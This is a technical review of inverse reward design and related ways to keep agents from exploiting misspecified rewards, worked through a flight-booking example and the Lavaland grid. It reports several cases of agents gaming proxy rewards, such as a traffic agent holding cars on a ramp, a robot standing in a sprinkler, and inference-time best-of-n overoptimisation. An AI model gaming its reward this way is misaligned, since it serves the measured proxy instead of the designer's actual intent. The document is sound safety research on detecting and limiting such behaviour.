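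In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the step-by-step version was substantially more robust, and that this choice affected the results more than the choice of reference point described below. They suspect that sampling explains this. The sample in the example happens to omit B, which penalises both stops and nights and values the mixed trip at exactly −20, but the step-by-step rule in effect combined A's weight on stops with D's weight on nights. On Rob's maps, the step-by-step rule can use a different sampled objective to capture the worst case for each type of terrain, while the whole-trajectory rule needs a single objective that captures the worst case for every type. The drawback of the step-by-step rule is that the agent may guard against a combination of weights that the posterior makes very unlikely.

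### Reference points

The worst-case rule has the flaw that its choice can depend on where each candidate's scale has its zero. If we measure every value relative to the overnight flight, that flight scores 0 under each candidate, and the daytime flight scores −2 under A, +1 under B and −2 under C. The daytime flight's worst case is then −2 and the overnight flight's is 0, so the agent switches to the overnight flight, even though nothing about Alice or the flights has changed. An agent that averages makes the same booking as before, because the average difference between the flights is still 0.76.

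Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that whichever option serves as the zero point, the worst-case rule will choose it over any alternative that isn't better under every sampled objective. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so the planner needs a principled reference point, and the researchers tried three.

The simplest reference is the initial state. If it scores 0 under every objective, a robot that is very unsure about the rewards ahead will tend to stay where it is. The second reference is the feature counts of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the design context, which for Alice is the $7 nonstop flight. An uncertain robot then tries to reproduce what it would have done there. The third subtracts cᵢ = log Σ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) from each value under wᵢ, where the sum runs over the available trajectories. The result is the log probability that a noisy chooser with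 objective wᵢ would take that trajectory, so a trajectory scores badly when a much better one was available.

| Reference point | Worst case, overnight | Worst case, daytime | Flight booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state (nothing booked) | −9 | −8 | Daytime |
| $7 flight from the design context | −2 | −1 | Daytime |
| Log sum over the two flights on offer | −1.31 | −2.13 | Overnight |
| The overnight flight | 0 | −2 | Overnight |

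The log sum favours the overnight flight because its largest loss against the daytime flight is 1, under B, while the daytime flight can lose 2. That choice would seem sensible to someone who cares most about avoiding regret, but not to someone who fears a bad flight.

In the preliminary comparison, the feature counts from the design context worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, which usually let Rob find a route much like one he already knew. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. The design-context feature counts would be less suitable where no familiar behaviour is possible.

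### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method in Lavaland, a simulated version of Alice and Rob's story. Rob moves in four directions over a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true objective is to reach the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training maps, which serve as Alice's design context, are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps are 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. A random generator produces maps in which neighbouring cells tend to match and the proportions stay close to these percentages.

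Rob has convenient features in two of the four conditions. In the side-effects condition, he has an indicator for each terrain, including lava. In the reward-hacking condition, he has the two sensors whose readings differ only for lava, each with three indicators. The researchers drew the specified reward at random in both conditions.

The other two conditions remove the lava indicator. Each cell instead produces an observation of 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depends on its terrain. Alice has in mind a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. In the raw-observation condition, she fits a linear function to 1,000 sample observations of the three terrains. In the classifier condition, she trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigns her rewards to the labels.

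The experiments measured the fraction of test runs in which Rob entered a lava cell. The baseline was a literal agent, which optimised the specified reward. The IRD agents used one of two approximations to the posterior, either sampling possible rewards or treating the reward as demonstrations. The paper reports the fractions only in a bar chart. With the terrain indicators and with the two sensors, the IRD agents avoided the lava much more reliably than the literal agent. The results with raw observations were essentially the same, which is more impressive because Rob had no feature that meant "lava". Many sets of 50 weights give the same rewards for dirt, grass and target but different rewards for lava, and the worst-case rule steered him away from cells where the rewards differed.

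All the agents did worse with classifier features. The classifier has to label every lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and on most maps it will probably label at least one as a target, which attracts the literal agent. IRD also does worse because it plans over terrain that the classifier has already labelled. It has to find weights on the raw observations that reproduce this behaviour, and estimate how uncertain those weights are. Practical systems may have the same problem, because a learned classifier often sits between the sensors and the reward.

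The outcome measure does not record whether Rob reached the target, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning method based on tests in the two simpler conditions, then reused those conditions in the main experiment. The Lavaland results show that the method can keep an agent out of unfamiliar terrain, but not how much useful work the agent gives up.

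### The cost of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their agent, Rob, avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. He would avoid a giant pot of gold on a test map much as he avoids lava, because the posterior is equally uncertain about the reward for each, which makes the worst case poor for both. Making Rob less cautious would lead him towards the lava as well as the gold.

In the flight example, booking the daytime flight protects Alice against a loss of 1 but exposes her to a loss of 2. Under the posterior probabilities, this caution costs her an expected 76 cents per booking. That may be reasonable when a mistake is irreversible, as it is for a robot in lava, but it makes little sense for an agent that books hundreds of cheap flights and could ask once about night travel.

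### Staying close to a base policy

Other methods leave the specified reward unchanged and limit how far the agent may pursue it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A specified reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes until the agent holds cars on the ramp.

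Their theorem limits the damage. Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ the gain in specified reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. If ρ is the correlation between the two rewards, then

G ≥ (1/ρ) [G̃ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the two policies differ in the share of time spent on each state and action. To calculate it, we square the new policy's share for each state and action, divide by the base policy's share, add up the results, and subtract 1 from the total.

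Suppose the specified reward is 1 on a fast road and 0 elsewhere. The base policy spends 10 per cent of its time on that road, the new policy spends 40 per cent, and they otherwise behave alike. Then G̃ = (0.4 − 0.1)/0.3 = 1 and χ² = 0.16/0.1 + 0.36/0.9 − 1 = 1. If ρ is 0.6, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6 ≈ 0.33. If the new policy earned the same specified reward by visiting rarer situations, so that χ² rose to 4, the bound would fall to −1 and would no longer guarantee any improvement.

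In practice, the agent maximises the specified reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². A stronger correlation calls for a smaller penalty. Companies that train language models already use a similar penalty, but theirs usually compares individual action probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The KL penalty also grows more slowly than χ² as behaviour becomes less familiar.

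They tested both penalties in five environments, including the traffic and pandemic simulations that Pan and colleagues used. In a diabetes simulation, the specified reward favoured cheap insulin. In a language-model test, a small reward model (a network that scores answers) supplied the specified reward, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The last environment was a grid where a robot earned specified reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered to it. The table gives median true reward, so higher is better.

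| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Specified reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

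Optimising the specified reward without a penalty was disastrous in every environment, while the χ² penalty improved on the base policy in all of them. (For the language model, penalising actions and penalising states and actions are equivalent.) In the pandemic environment, however, the penalised agent closed only about a tenth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The table's results for every penalty are also optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that earned the most true reward. A designer who could measure true reward to choose the strength would have less need for a proxy.

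The theorem also requires that the agent take an action in a state only if the base policy might take it there. This rules out crossing lava if the base policy has never done so, but it also rules out collecting the pot of gold. IRD can be more permissive because its uncertainty is about the weights on features. It can be confident about a new map of familiar dirt and grass, whereas a method that compares states may treat the map as unfamiliar.

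### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, combine this idea with worst-case planning. They consider every reward function that has correlation ρ with the specified reward under the base policy, and look for the policy whose lowest value across that set is highest. In the notation above, the worst case has an exact formula:

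G ≥ ρG̃ − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − G̃²).

For the policy that spends 40 per cent of its time on the fast road, this bound guarantees a gain of 0.6 instead of 0.33. But it does not show any more policies to be better than the base policy, because both bounds are positive exactly when G̃ exceeds √((1 − ρ²) χ²). The bounds differ in the size of the gain they guarantee, and so in which policy ranks best.

The formula also depends on a reference point. Liu and colleagues assume that every reward in the set has the same average and spread under the base policy, so the base policy is equally good whichever reward is the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly measured values relative to the feature counts from the design context.

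The set contains some very strange rewards, and Liu and colleagues worry that planning for all of them makes the agent too conservative. Their second version allows only weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. Across the environments where they compared the two, each version did best in the kind of worst case it was designed for. When the true reward used in evaluation had features that were missing in training, the general version did only slightly worse, but the linear version lost its advantage. Alice's case is similar, because Rob can't guard against lava if the list of features omits it. The designer can still use the linear version to see which weights would hurt a policy most, which could help her revise the reward.

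Both versions had better worst cases than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in these tests. Some of the improvement came from better estimation. Nobody can compute χ² directly in a large environment, so the agent trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Training that network for longer also improved the older method's worst case and reduced the time its policies spent in situations the base policy never visits. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that entered such situations from the worst-case figures and reported the time spent there separately. The exclusion is understandable because the true reward there could be anything, but these are also the runs where an agent is most likely to meet an unforeseen hazard such as lava.

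The correlation remains a weak point. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each environment and kept the one whose policy did best in the worst case. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in the diabetes simulation. This procedure avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't measure how good the proxy is, and they concede that there is no principled way to choose the value.

### Hedging when choosing among outputs

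Optimisation can also be limited after training, when a language model generates several answers and a reward model scores them. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the risk of picking the highest-scoring answer to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The more answers the system generates, the more likely it is that the highest score is an overestimate.

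For example, suppose answers have ranks from 0 to 1 by specified reward, and each answer's true value equals its rank, except that the top 10 per cent are worthless. A random answer is worth 0.41 on average. Choosing the answer with the highest specified reward yields an average true value of 0.49 from three random answers, 0.29 from ten, and less than 0.01 from fifty. The average for best-of-n is [n/(n + 1)] × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, which peaks at n = 3.

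Khalaf and colleagues prove that the curve has at most one turning point for best-of-n and several related methods. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows the true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. A search for the best setting therefore has at most one turning point to find, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a set of answers with both specified and true scores. The designer has to collect the true scores once, perhaps from a more expensive model acting as a judge.

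HedgeTune can adjust n itself, or the temperature in soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random, with high-scoring answers more likely to be picked. At the best temperature, specified and true scores are uncorrelated among the answers the system would return, so optimizing the specified score harder would not raise the true score. HedgeTune can also tune best-of-Poisson, a new method that draws the number of answers at random around a chosen average. When scores are evenly spread, best-of-Poisson comes very close to the best possible trade-off between specified reward and KL divergence from the original model.

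In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between specified and true scores for the top 5 per cent. Tuning the temperature then raised the true reward by 10 per cent over best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a second test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one. Where the true reward rose and then fell, tuning kept it at its peak. In some runs the specified reward was misleading from the start, and the best policy was to ignore it. The "true" reward in this test was also a learned model, so the results show that hedging can limit the effect of one model's errors on another model's scores, but they don't directly measure how well hedging serves people's actual preferences.

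### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a theoretical argument for limits of this kind. It considers rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and optimises the specified reward perfectly. It defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v, which is no higher than the performance of the best policy chosen without any information. For example, a randomly initialised robot that falls over and lies still is useless but harmless, while a highly capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world to suit that goal.

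The main theorem concerns the number of bits of information that the specified reward carries about the true one. To avoid catastrophe, that number must be at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and q is the average true reward from optimising an unrelated objective, plus half a standard deviation. The bound grows as p falls, because the designer must give enough information to identify a good outcome whichever outcomes turn out to be possible.

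The paper illustrates the theorem with a coding agent, for which describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Whether the bound gets that large depends on q. If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is no great burden. For the bound to reach terabytes per outcome, q would have to be extremely close to zero.

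The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Alice's objective doesn't meet this assumption, because the same three weights determine the value of every flight. A second theorem reaches a similar bound for outcomes that fall into known groups whose members share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of one another. The result is best taken as a warning about objectives with very little structure.

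The paper's third theorem is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can supply, some combination of specified reward and level of optimisation will beat the best uninformed policy, provided that some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof does not show how to find that level, and Laidlaw and colleagues and Liu and colleagues face the same difficulty in setting their penalties. All three theorems assume that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, so they do not cover an agent that can go back and ask her about night flights.

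## Asking the designer for more evidence

Of the things that affect the booking, the agent is now unsure only whether Alice minds flying at night, and it can ask her. Mindermann and colleagues propose a kind of question that she can answer by comparing flights instead of weights. In the version adapted here, the agent shows her the $6 overnight flight and the $8 daytime flight and offers two rewards, (−1, 0, 0), which would book the overnight flight, and (−1, 0, −3), which would book the daytime flight. Alice picks the reward whose booking she prefers.

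The observation model is the same as before, except that the sum has only two terms. With β = 1, Alice picks the daytime reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 if her objective is B, and with probability 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 if it is A or C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the question | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Chance of picking the daytime reward | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Probability if she picks the daytime reward | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
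| Probability if she picks the overnight reward | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

If she picks the daytime reward, the average value of the overnight flight falls from −7.24 to −8.43. The daytime flight is still worth −8, so an agent that plans with averages now books it.

The agent can also work out in advance what an answer is worth. A perfect answer would remove the expected regret of booking the overnight flight, so it is worth about $0.41. Her real answer is less reliable. There is a 0.30 chance that B is right and she picks the daytime reward, which gains $1, and a 0.07 chance that she picks it by mistake, which loses $2. Asking her is therefore worth about $0.16.

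### A separate reward for each environment

Alice could also write another reward. Ordinarily she would revise A until it worked for both pairs of flights, and with more environments this becomes tedious, because a change that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and leave the agent to combine them. They assume that each written reward depends only on the intended objective and its own environment. The likelihoods then multiply:

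P(w | v₁, …, vₙ, M₁, …, Mₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(vₙ | w, Mₙ).

Suppose Alice writes A for the original flights and B for the later pair, choosing from A, B and C each time. The probability of B then rises to 0.86, slightly higher than after the two-reward question. This is because two of the three rewards on the list would book the overnight flight, so she is less likely to have ended up with the daytime flight by accident.

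The calculation uses only the flight that each reward books. Averaging the weights Alice wrote would not work, because they don't always reflect what she values. For the later pair alone, a reward of −1 for overnight travel and 0 for everything else books the right flight, but its zero on price doesn't mean that she is indifferent to fares.

Ratner and colleagues tested the idea with paid online participants who adjusted weights with sliders. In one study, 30 people designed rewards for navigating five grid worlds. In another, 60 people designed rewards for a robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time than designing one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. The differences were smaller, at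 25.7 per cent for time and 43.6 per cent for regret, in follow-up grid-world experiments that varied the difficulty and number of environments.

Some of the lower regret could have come from the inference rather than the separate designs. Ratner and colleagues checked this by applying the same inference to the single reward that participants wrote for all environments. The inference helped, but separate design still had significantly lower regret in both main studies.

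The follow-up experiments also suggest when the extra rewards are worth writing. Separate design did best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were trivial under either method, and with all five, the designer had to set every weight each time, so the two methods performed about the same. Separate design was clearly faster with five environments, but the difference was not significant with three, seven or nine. Participants in all these studies were copying an on-screen path that the experimenters had generated from a hidden reward. A real designer has to decide what good behaviour looks like, and the studies didn't measure how long that takes.

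### Choosing from a few candidate rewards

In active IRD, the method of Mindermann and colleagues, the designer makes a series of choices like the one about night flights instead of writing a reward function. Each question offers a small set of rewards, and the agent updates its posterior after every answer.

Asking Alice to choose from a small set of rewards can also reveal information that a single written reward cannot. Suppose a $5 nonstop daytime flight were on sale alongside the $6 overnight flight and the $8 daytime flight. Alice would want the $5 flight under A, B or C, so if she reliably wrote a reward that booked it, the agent would learn nothing about her view of overnight flights, however often she did this. The agent could instead offer her only rewards that book one of the other two flights. One of those rewards would have to favour high fares, which looks absurd as a statement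 of what Alice wants, but she only has to compare the bookings. Naming the best of three behaviours distinguishes three cases, while comparing them in pairs can distinguish all six possible orders.

The agent chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − Σ P(w) H(answer | w).

H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the agent already knew Alice's objective. Without it, the agent would favour questions that she answers almost at random. For the night question, the gain is 0.952 − 0.656 ≈ 0.30 bits.

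A question can provide information without improving the agent's decision. Suppose the agent instead returned to the original flights and offered A and C again. This would gain 0.34 bits, because the answer separates C from the other two candidates, so an agent that maximises information would ask about stops first. But neither answer would change the later booking, because A and C agree about it and the probability of B stays below two thirds. Maximising information makes more sense for an agent that will face many kinds of choices than for one making a single booking.

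A discrete query offers a list of complete rewards. To find the best list of five from a pool of 100, the agent would have to evaluate about 75 million combinations. Mindermann and colleagues instead build the list greedily. They start with a random reward and repeatedly add the one that raises the expected gain most, which takes about 500 evaluations.

Rewards that differ in many weights may be hard for the designer to compare, so a feature query fixes most of the weights and lets her set one or a few. In the flight example, Alice would move a slider for the overnight weight while the price weight stayed at −1, and see the booking change from the overnight to the daytime flight as the penalty passed $2. Her setting would show whether she would pay more than $2 to avoid the overnight flight, but not whether she would pay $3 or $10. The fixed weights determine which trade-off she sees, so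 the method also optimises them, by gradient descent.

Mindermann and colleagues tested both types of query in two simulated domains. In the flight-shopping domain, the agent chose from 100 flights described by 20 randomly generated features. In "Chilly World", it moved around a 10-by-10 grid with walls and 20 objects, approaching hot ones and avoiding cold ones if it acted as intended. In each experiment, the researchers asked 20 queries in one training environment and measured regret in 100 others, where the agent planned using the average of its posterior.

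Full IRD, in which the designer chooses from every possible reward, served as the comparison and was also repeated 20 times. It did better on the first query, because choosing from a longer list identifies the best behaviour sooner. But even randomly chosen small queries led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five answers. Greedy selection improved on random queries, especially later, when little uncertainty remained, and it matched a search over 10,000 random queries. Feature queries worked well even with a single free weight.

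A program, rather than a person, answered these queries. It used the same observation model that the agent used to interpret the answers, with β set to 0.5 on both sides. The results therefore show how much the agent can learn from the queries when its model of the designer is exactly right. Mindermann and colleagues also found that longer discrete queries reduced total regret, but this result assumes that a person compares ten rewards as carefully as two.

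### Finding a revealing environment

The original flights can't separate A from B, so *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the agent look for an environment that can. The designer writes a reward, and the agent updates its posterior and proposes the environment with the highest expected information gain. The designer then revises her reward or writes a separate one for the new environment.

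In the test, a car had to merge into the leftmost lane around other vehicles and traffic cones. With simulated designers, proposed environments reduced regret faster than random or maximally crowded ones. Crowding was a poor guide to where a reward would fail. For example, in one proposed environment, a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, the car crashed.

He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' true objectives, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road. The proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average. Some of the cases that experts rated worst broke no rules. In several of them the car narrowly missed another car, which a search for rule violations would not have found.

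Somebody has to supply the set of possible environments, and He and Dragan warn that the method works best if this set covers everything the car will meet. If Alice's simulator has no lava in it, Rob can't propose a map with lava. A designer who notices something missing can add a feature, and the agent then reinterprets all her earlier rewards with a weight for that feature included. Each proposal also takes a lot of computation, because the agent must solve a planning problem for every sampled objective in every environment it considers.

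Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments for demonstrations instead of written rewards, and they use a different criterion. For each environment, the agent finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under its current posterior. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that lowest regret is highest:

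maximise over M the value of min over policies of E[regret in M].

In the flight example, the agent's best booking among the original flights is the $7 one, with an expected regret of 0.18. Its best booking from the pair of night flights has an expected regret of 0.41. Under this criterion, the agent therefore asks about the night flights, whereas under information gain it chose another question about stops.

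In one experiment, a person had to reach one of three goal squares in a maze while avoiding lava, and the agent could move the walls. After two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the agent had located all three goals and most of the lava. When the maze stayed the same, the person always went to the nearest goal and the agent never learned about the others. Random mazes also failed, partly because some had no route to any goal.

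The advantage over random environments was less consistent in simulated control tasks. The table shows how well policies trained on the learned rewards performed in new environments, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

| Environments used for the 50 demonstrations | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by expected regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
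| Chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment only | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

In every task, using several environments worked better than using one. Choosing them carefully helped in the maze and in Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, choosing them at random did slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. When planning takes a lot of computation, a designer might reasonably start with a varied random set and search for particular environments only if the agent still does badly.

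*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the environment and the question together. The agent samples several objectives from its posterior, keeps those that differ most, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison would be most informative. An outer search repeats this while changing the environment, for example by turning a grass road into a gravel one. Tung and colleagues report more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and participants in their user study found the questions less mentally demanding. Each trajectory in a question is the best one for some plausible objective, which probably makes it easier to judge than random movement.

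### Asking during deployment

The designer may not know which environments matter until the agent is in use. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the agent stores the environments it encounters until it has a batch, then chooses one set of candidate rewards to ask the designer about in all of them. The designer picks the best reward separately for each environment. The agent updates its posterior after every answer and carries the result into the next batch. It plans cautiously because it has to act in a new environment before it can ask about it.

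In simulated 12-by-12 grids, ordinary Active IRD in a single environment came close to the best behaviour after about 50 queries but never fully identified the reward. The batch method identified it after one query in the most favourable setting and six in the least favourable. The one query covered ten environments and the six covered five each, so the batch method needed 10 to 30 separate answers, still fewer than 50. When Liampas introduced new features with each batch, the agent needed about 40 answers. A program supplied the answers here too.

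Liampas tried to reduce the designer's work by asking for one answer per batch, but the posterior then never settled on a single reward. With the cautious planner, the agent also tended to stay near its starting point while it was unsure, and it earned much less reward. Batches suit an agent whose early mistakes are tolerable and whose designer can answer regularly, as Alice does when she reviews a week of bookings.

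### Cutting down the possible weights

The methods described so far keep a probability for every objective, so one careless answer does limited damage. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a stricter approach for linear rewards, in which the agent keeps only the region of weights consistent with every answer so far. Each comparison between two outcomes divides that region with a flat boundary, and the answer removes one side. The agent invents outcomes that place the boundary near the middle of the region.

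When only one weight is unknown, the agent can narrow it down by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose Alice's penalty for overnight travel lies between $0 and $8. The agent asks whether she would pay $4 extra to avoid a night flight. If she says no, the range becomes $0 to $4. If she would then pay $2, it becomes $2 to $4. Five answers narrow the range to a width of 25 cents. With n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the initial region and ε is the error the designer will accept. Doubling the precision therefore takes only a few more questions.

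The guarantee depends on consistent answers. If Alice would pay $3 but mistakenly refuses to pay $2, the agent permanently discards the correct value, and all her later answers will appear to fit the wrong region. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so we don't know how often real designers would make this mistake. Their framework starts with a useful step that the other methods lack. Before anyone sets a weight, the designer lists her objectives, asks why each one matters, and looks for measurable quantities that capture the answers.

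A designer whose reward is mostly good can keep it and add a correction. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on the specified reward, ask a person to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older system, and learn the correction from her answers. Training keeps the correction close to zero where the person agrees with the specified reward. Where she disagrees, the correction mainly lowers the score of the behaviour she rejected, because most reward hacking comes from behaviour that the reward overrates. If Alice prefers the daytime flight, the correction has to take more than $2 off the overnight flight's reward.

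Repairing a reward with preference comparisons requires no prior, and it can start from a reward that already produces bad behaviour in the design context, which conflicts with IRD's basic assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, on the reward-hacking simulations of Pan and colleagues, repair needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, though here too a model generated the preferences. The method produces a single corrected reward with no measure of the remaining uncertainty, so the agent can't tell when it needs to ask again.

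### When to stop asking

The simplest test compares the value of a perfect answer with the cost of asking. For a single booking, a perfect answer is worth 41 cents, and no real answer can be worth more, so the agent shouldn't interrupt Alice if a minute of her time costs more than that. If one answer would apply to a hundred similar bookings, the limit is $41, and asking is clearly worthwhile. A perfect answer is also worth more to a cautious agent that would book the daytime flight by default. It saves an expected $1.18, because it would often let the agent take the cheaper flight.

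One answer can leave the value of a further, perfect answer almost unchanged. After Alice picks the daytime reward, a perfect answer is still worth $0.38, because there is a 19 per cent chance that the new booking is wrong and a mistake now costs $2. Asking her the same question again would be worth about $0.11 if her errors were independent, but nothing if she would repeat the same error. In that case, asking about a different pair of flights would be a better test.

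Kleine Buening and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent faces many environments and the lowest expected regret is zero in each, then planning with the average objective is optimal in all of them. With noisy answers, this regret will rarely reach exactly zero, so a designer can set a tolerance and stop when the regret is below it in every environment. The tolerance should be much smaller where a mistake is irreversible.

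Other common stopping points are less informative. Tung and colleagues stop after a fixed number of questions, which controls the designer's effort but not the agent's error. Stopping when the posterior has narrowed can be misleading. In one experiment by Mindermann and colleagues, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the agent considered only simple weighted sums. It became confident and still had high regret in new environments. Once it could consider combinations, it did well even with questions about simple weighted sums. A designer should therefore keep some environments out of the questioning and check the agent's behaviour in them before stopping.

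She should also start again when a new feature appears, for instance if an airline begins selling flights with a change of airport.

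## Testing the assumptions about the designer

The posterior over Alice's objectives rests on five assumptions about how she works:

1. The agent knows which cases she considered.
2. She checked the agent's behaviour in those cases and chose a reward that was nearly the best one available to her.
3. The agent knows how she expected it to plan.
4. The candidate objectives include the one she has in mind.
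5. Her mistakes are random, so they tend to cancel out as she supplies more evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method with simulated designers and left systematic errors and studies of real designers to future work. Since then, some researchers have watched people write rewards, and others have worked out how a wrong model of the person affects the inference.

### The cases she considered

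An error in the record of the design context can make the agent treat a designer's oversight as evidence of what she wants. Suppose the record says that Alice tested reward A on both pairs of flights, although she only tested it on the first. The agent then assumes that she saw A book the $6 overnight flight and was satisfied. With β = 1, the probability of B drops from 0.41 to 0.19. An agent that averages over the worst half of its posterior would choose the daytime flight with the correct record, but it books the overnight one with this record. Leaving out a case that Alice did test usually does less harm, because the agent only stays unsure about something she had settled, so it is safer to assume the narrower context when the record is doubtful.

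Written records are often incomplete. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on driving with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from the rewards it receives. They examined 10 in detail, and only one fully described its reward function, time step, conditions for ending a run, and discount factor (the number that multiplies a reward for each step of delay). The reviewers had to ask the other research teams for the missing details. Without these details, nobody can work out what behaviour a reward would have produced.

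Even a complete specification can overstate what the designer saw. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the hungry and thirsty creature from the experiments of Singh and colleagues. Food and water could appear in 12 arrangements, and the program drew a new one each time a participant trained an agent. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. While 83 per cent submitted a reward whose optimal policy was right when food and water were in adjacent corners, only 47 per cent submitted one that also worked for opposite corners. One participant's reward gave half a point for every step on which the creature was hungry but not thirsty, so when the food was far away, the best policy under that reward was to stay by the water.

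Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, and the pattern fits its premise that a reward can work in some cases and fail in others. But the agent should treat as the design context only the arrangements that came up while the designer was training agents, which the training software can record automatically. If it used all 12 arrangements, it would treat the creature's failure to eat as something she had seen and accepted.

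### How well she chose

Designers usually arrive at a reward by trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum of features and adjusted it until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. A designer who keeps adjusting the reward until the behaviour looks good is doing roughly what IRD's observation model assumes, so this practice is not in itself an objection to IRD. However, the resulting reward may be far from the best available.

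To check the driving rewards, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the crash a higher total. They then calculated how often a car could crash before a reward would favour leaving it parked. Suppose a reward gives 10 points for completing a 10-kilometre trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing halfway. Five completed trips then balance one crash, so any car that drives more than 55 kilometres per crash earns more than a parked one. None of the nine rewards required driving as safe as that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

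The researchers who chose these numbers may still have cared about crashes. Knox and colleagues discuss the defence that a large crash penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly not to move at all. A designer facing that problem might lower the penalty to get the car moving. An agent that ignored this possibility and assumed a high β would misread her, because it would treat the reward as if she had chosen it carefully for a competent driver.

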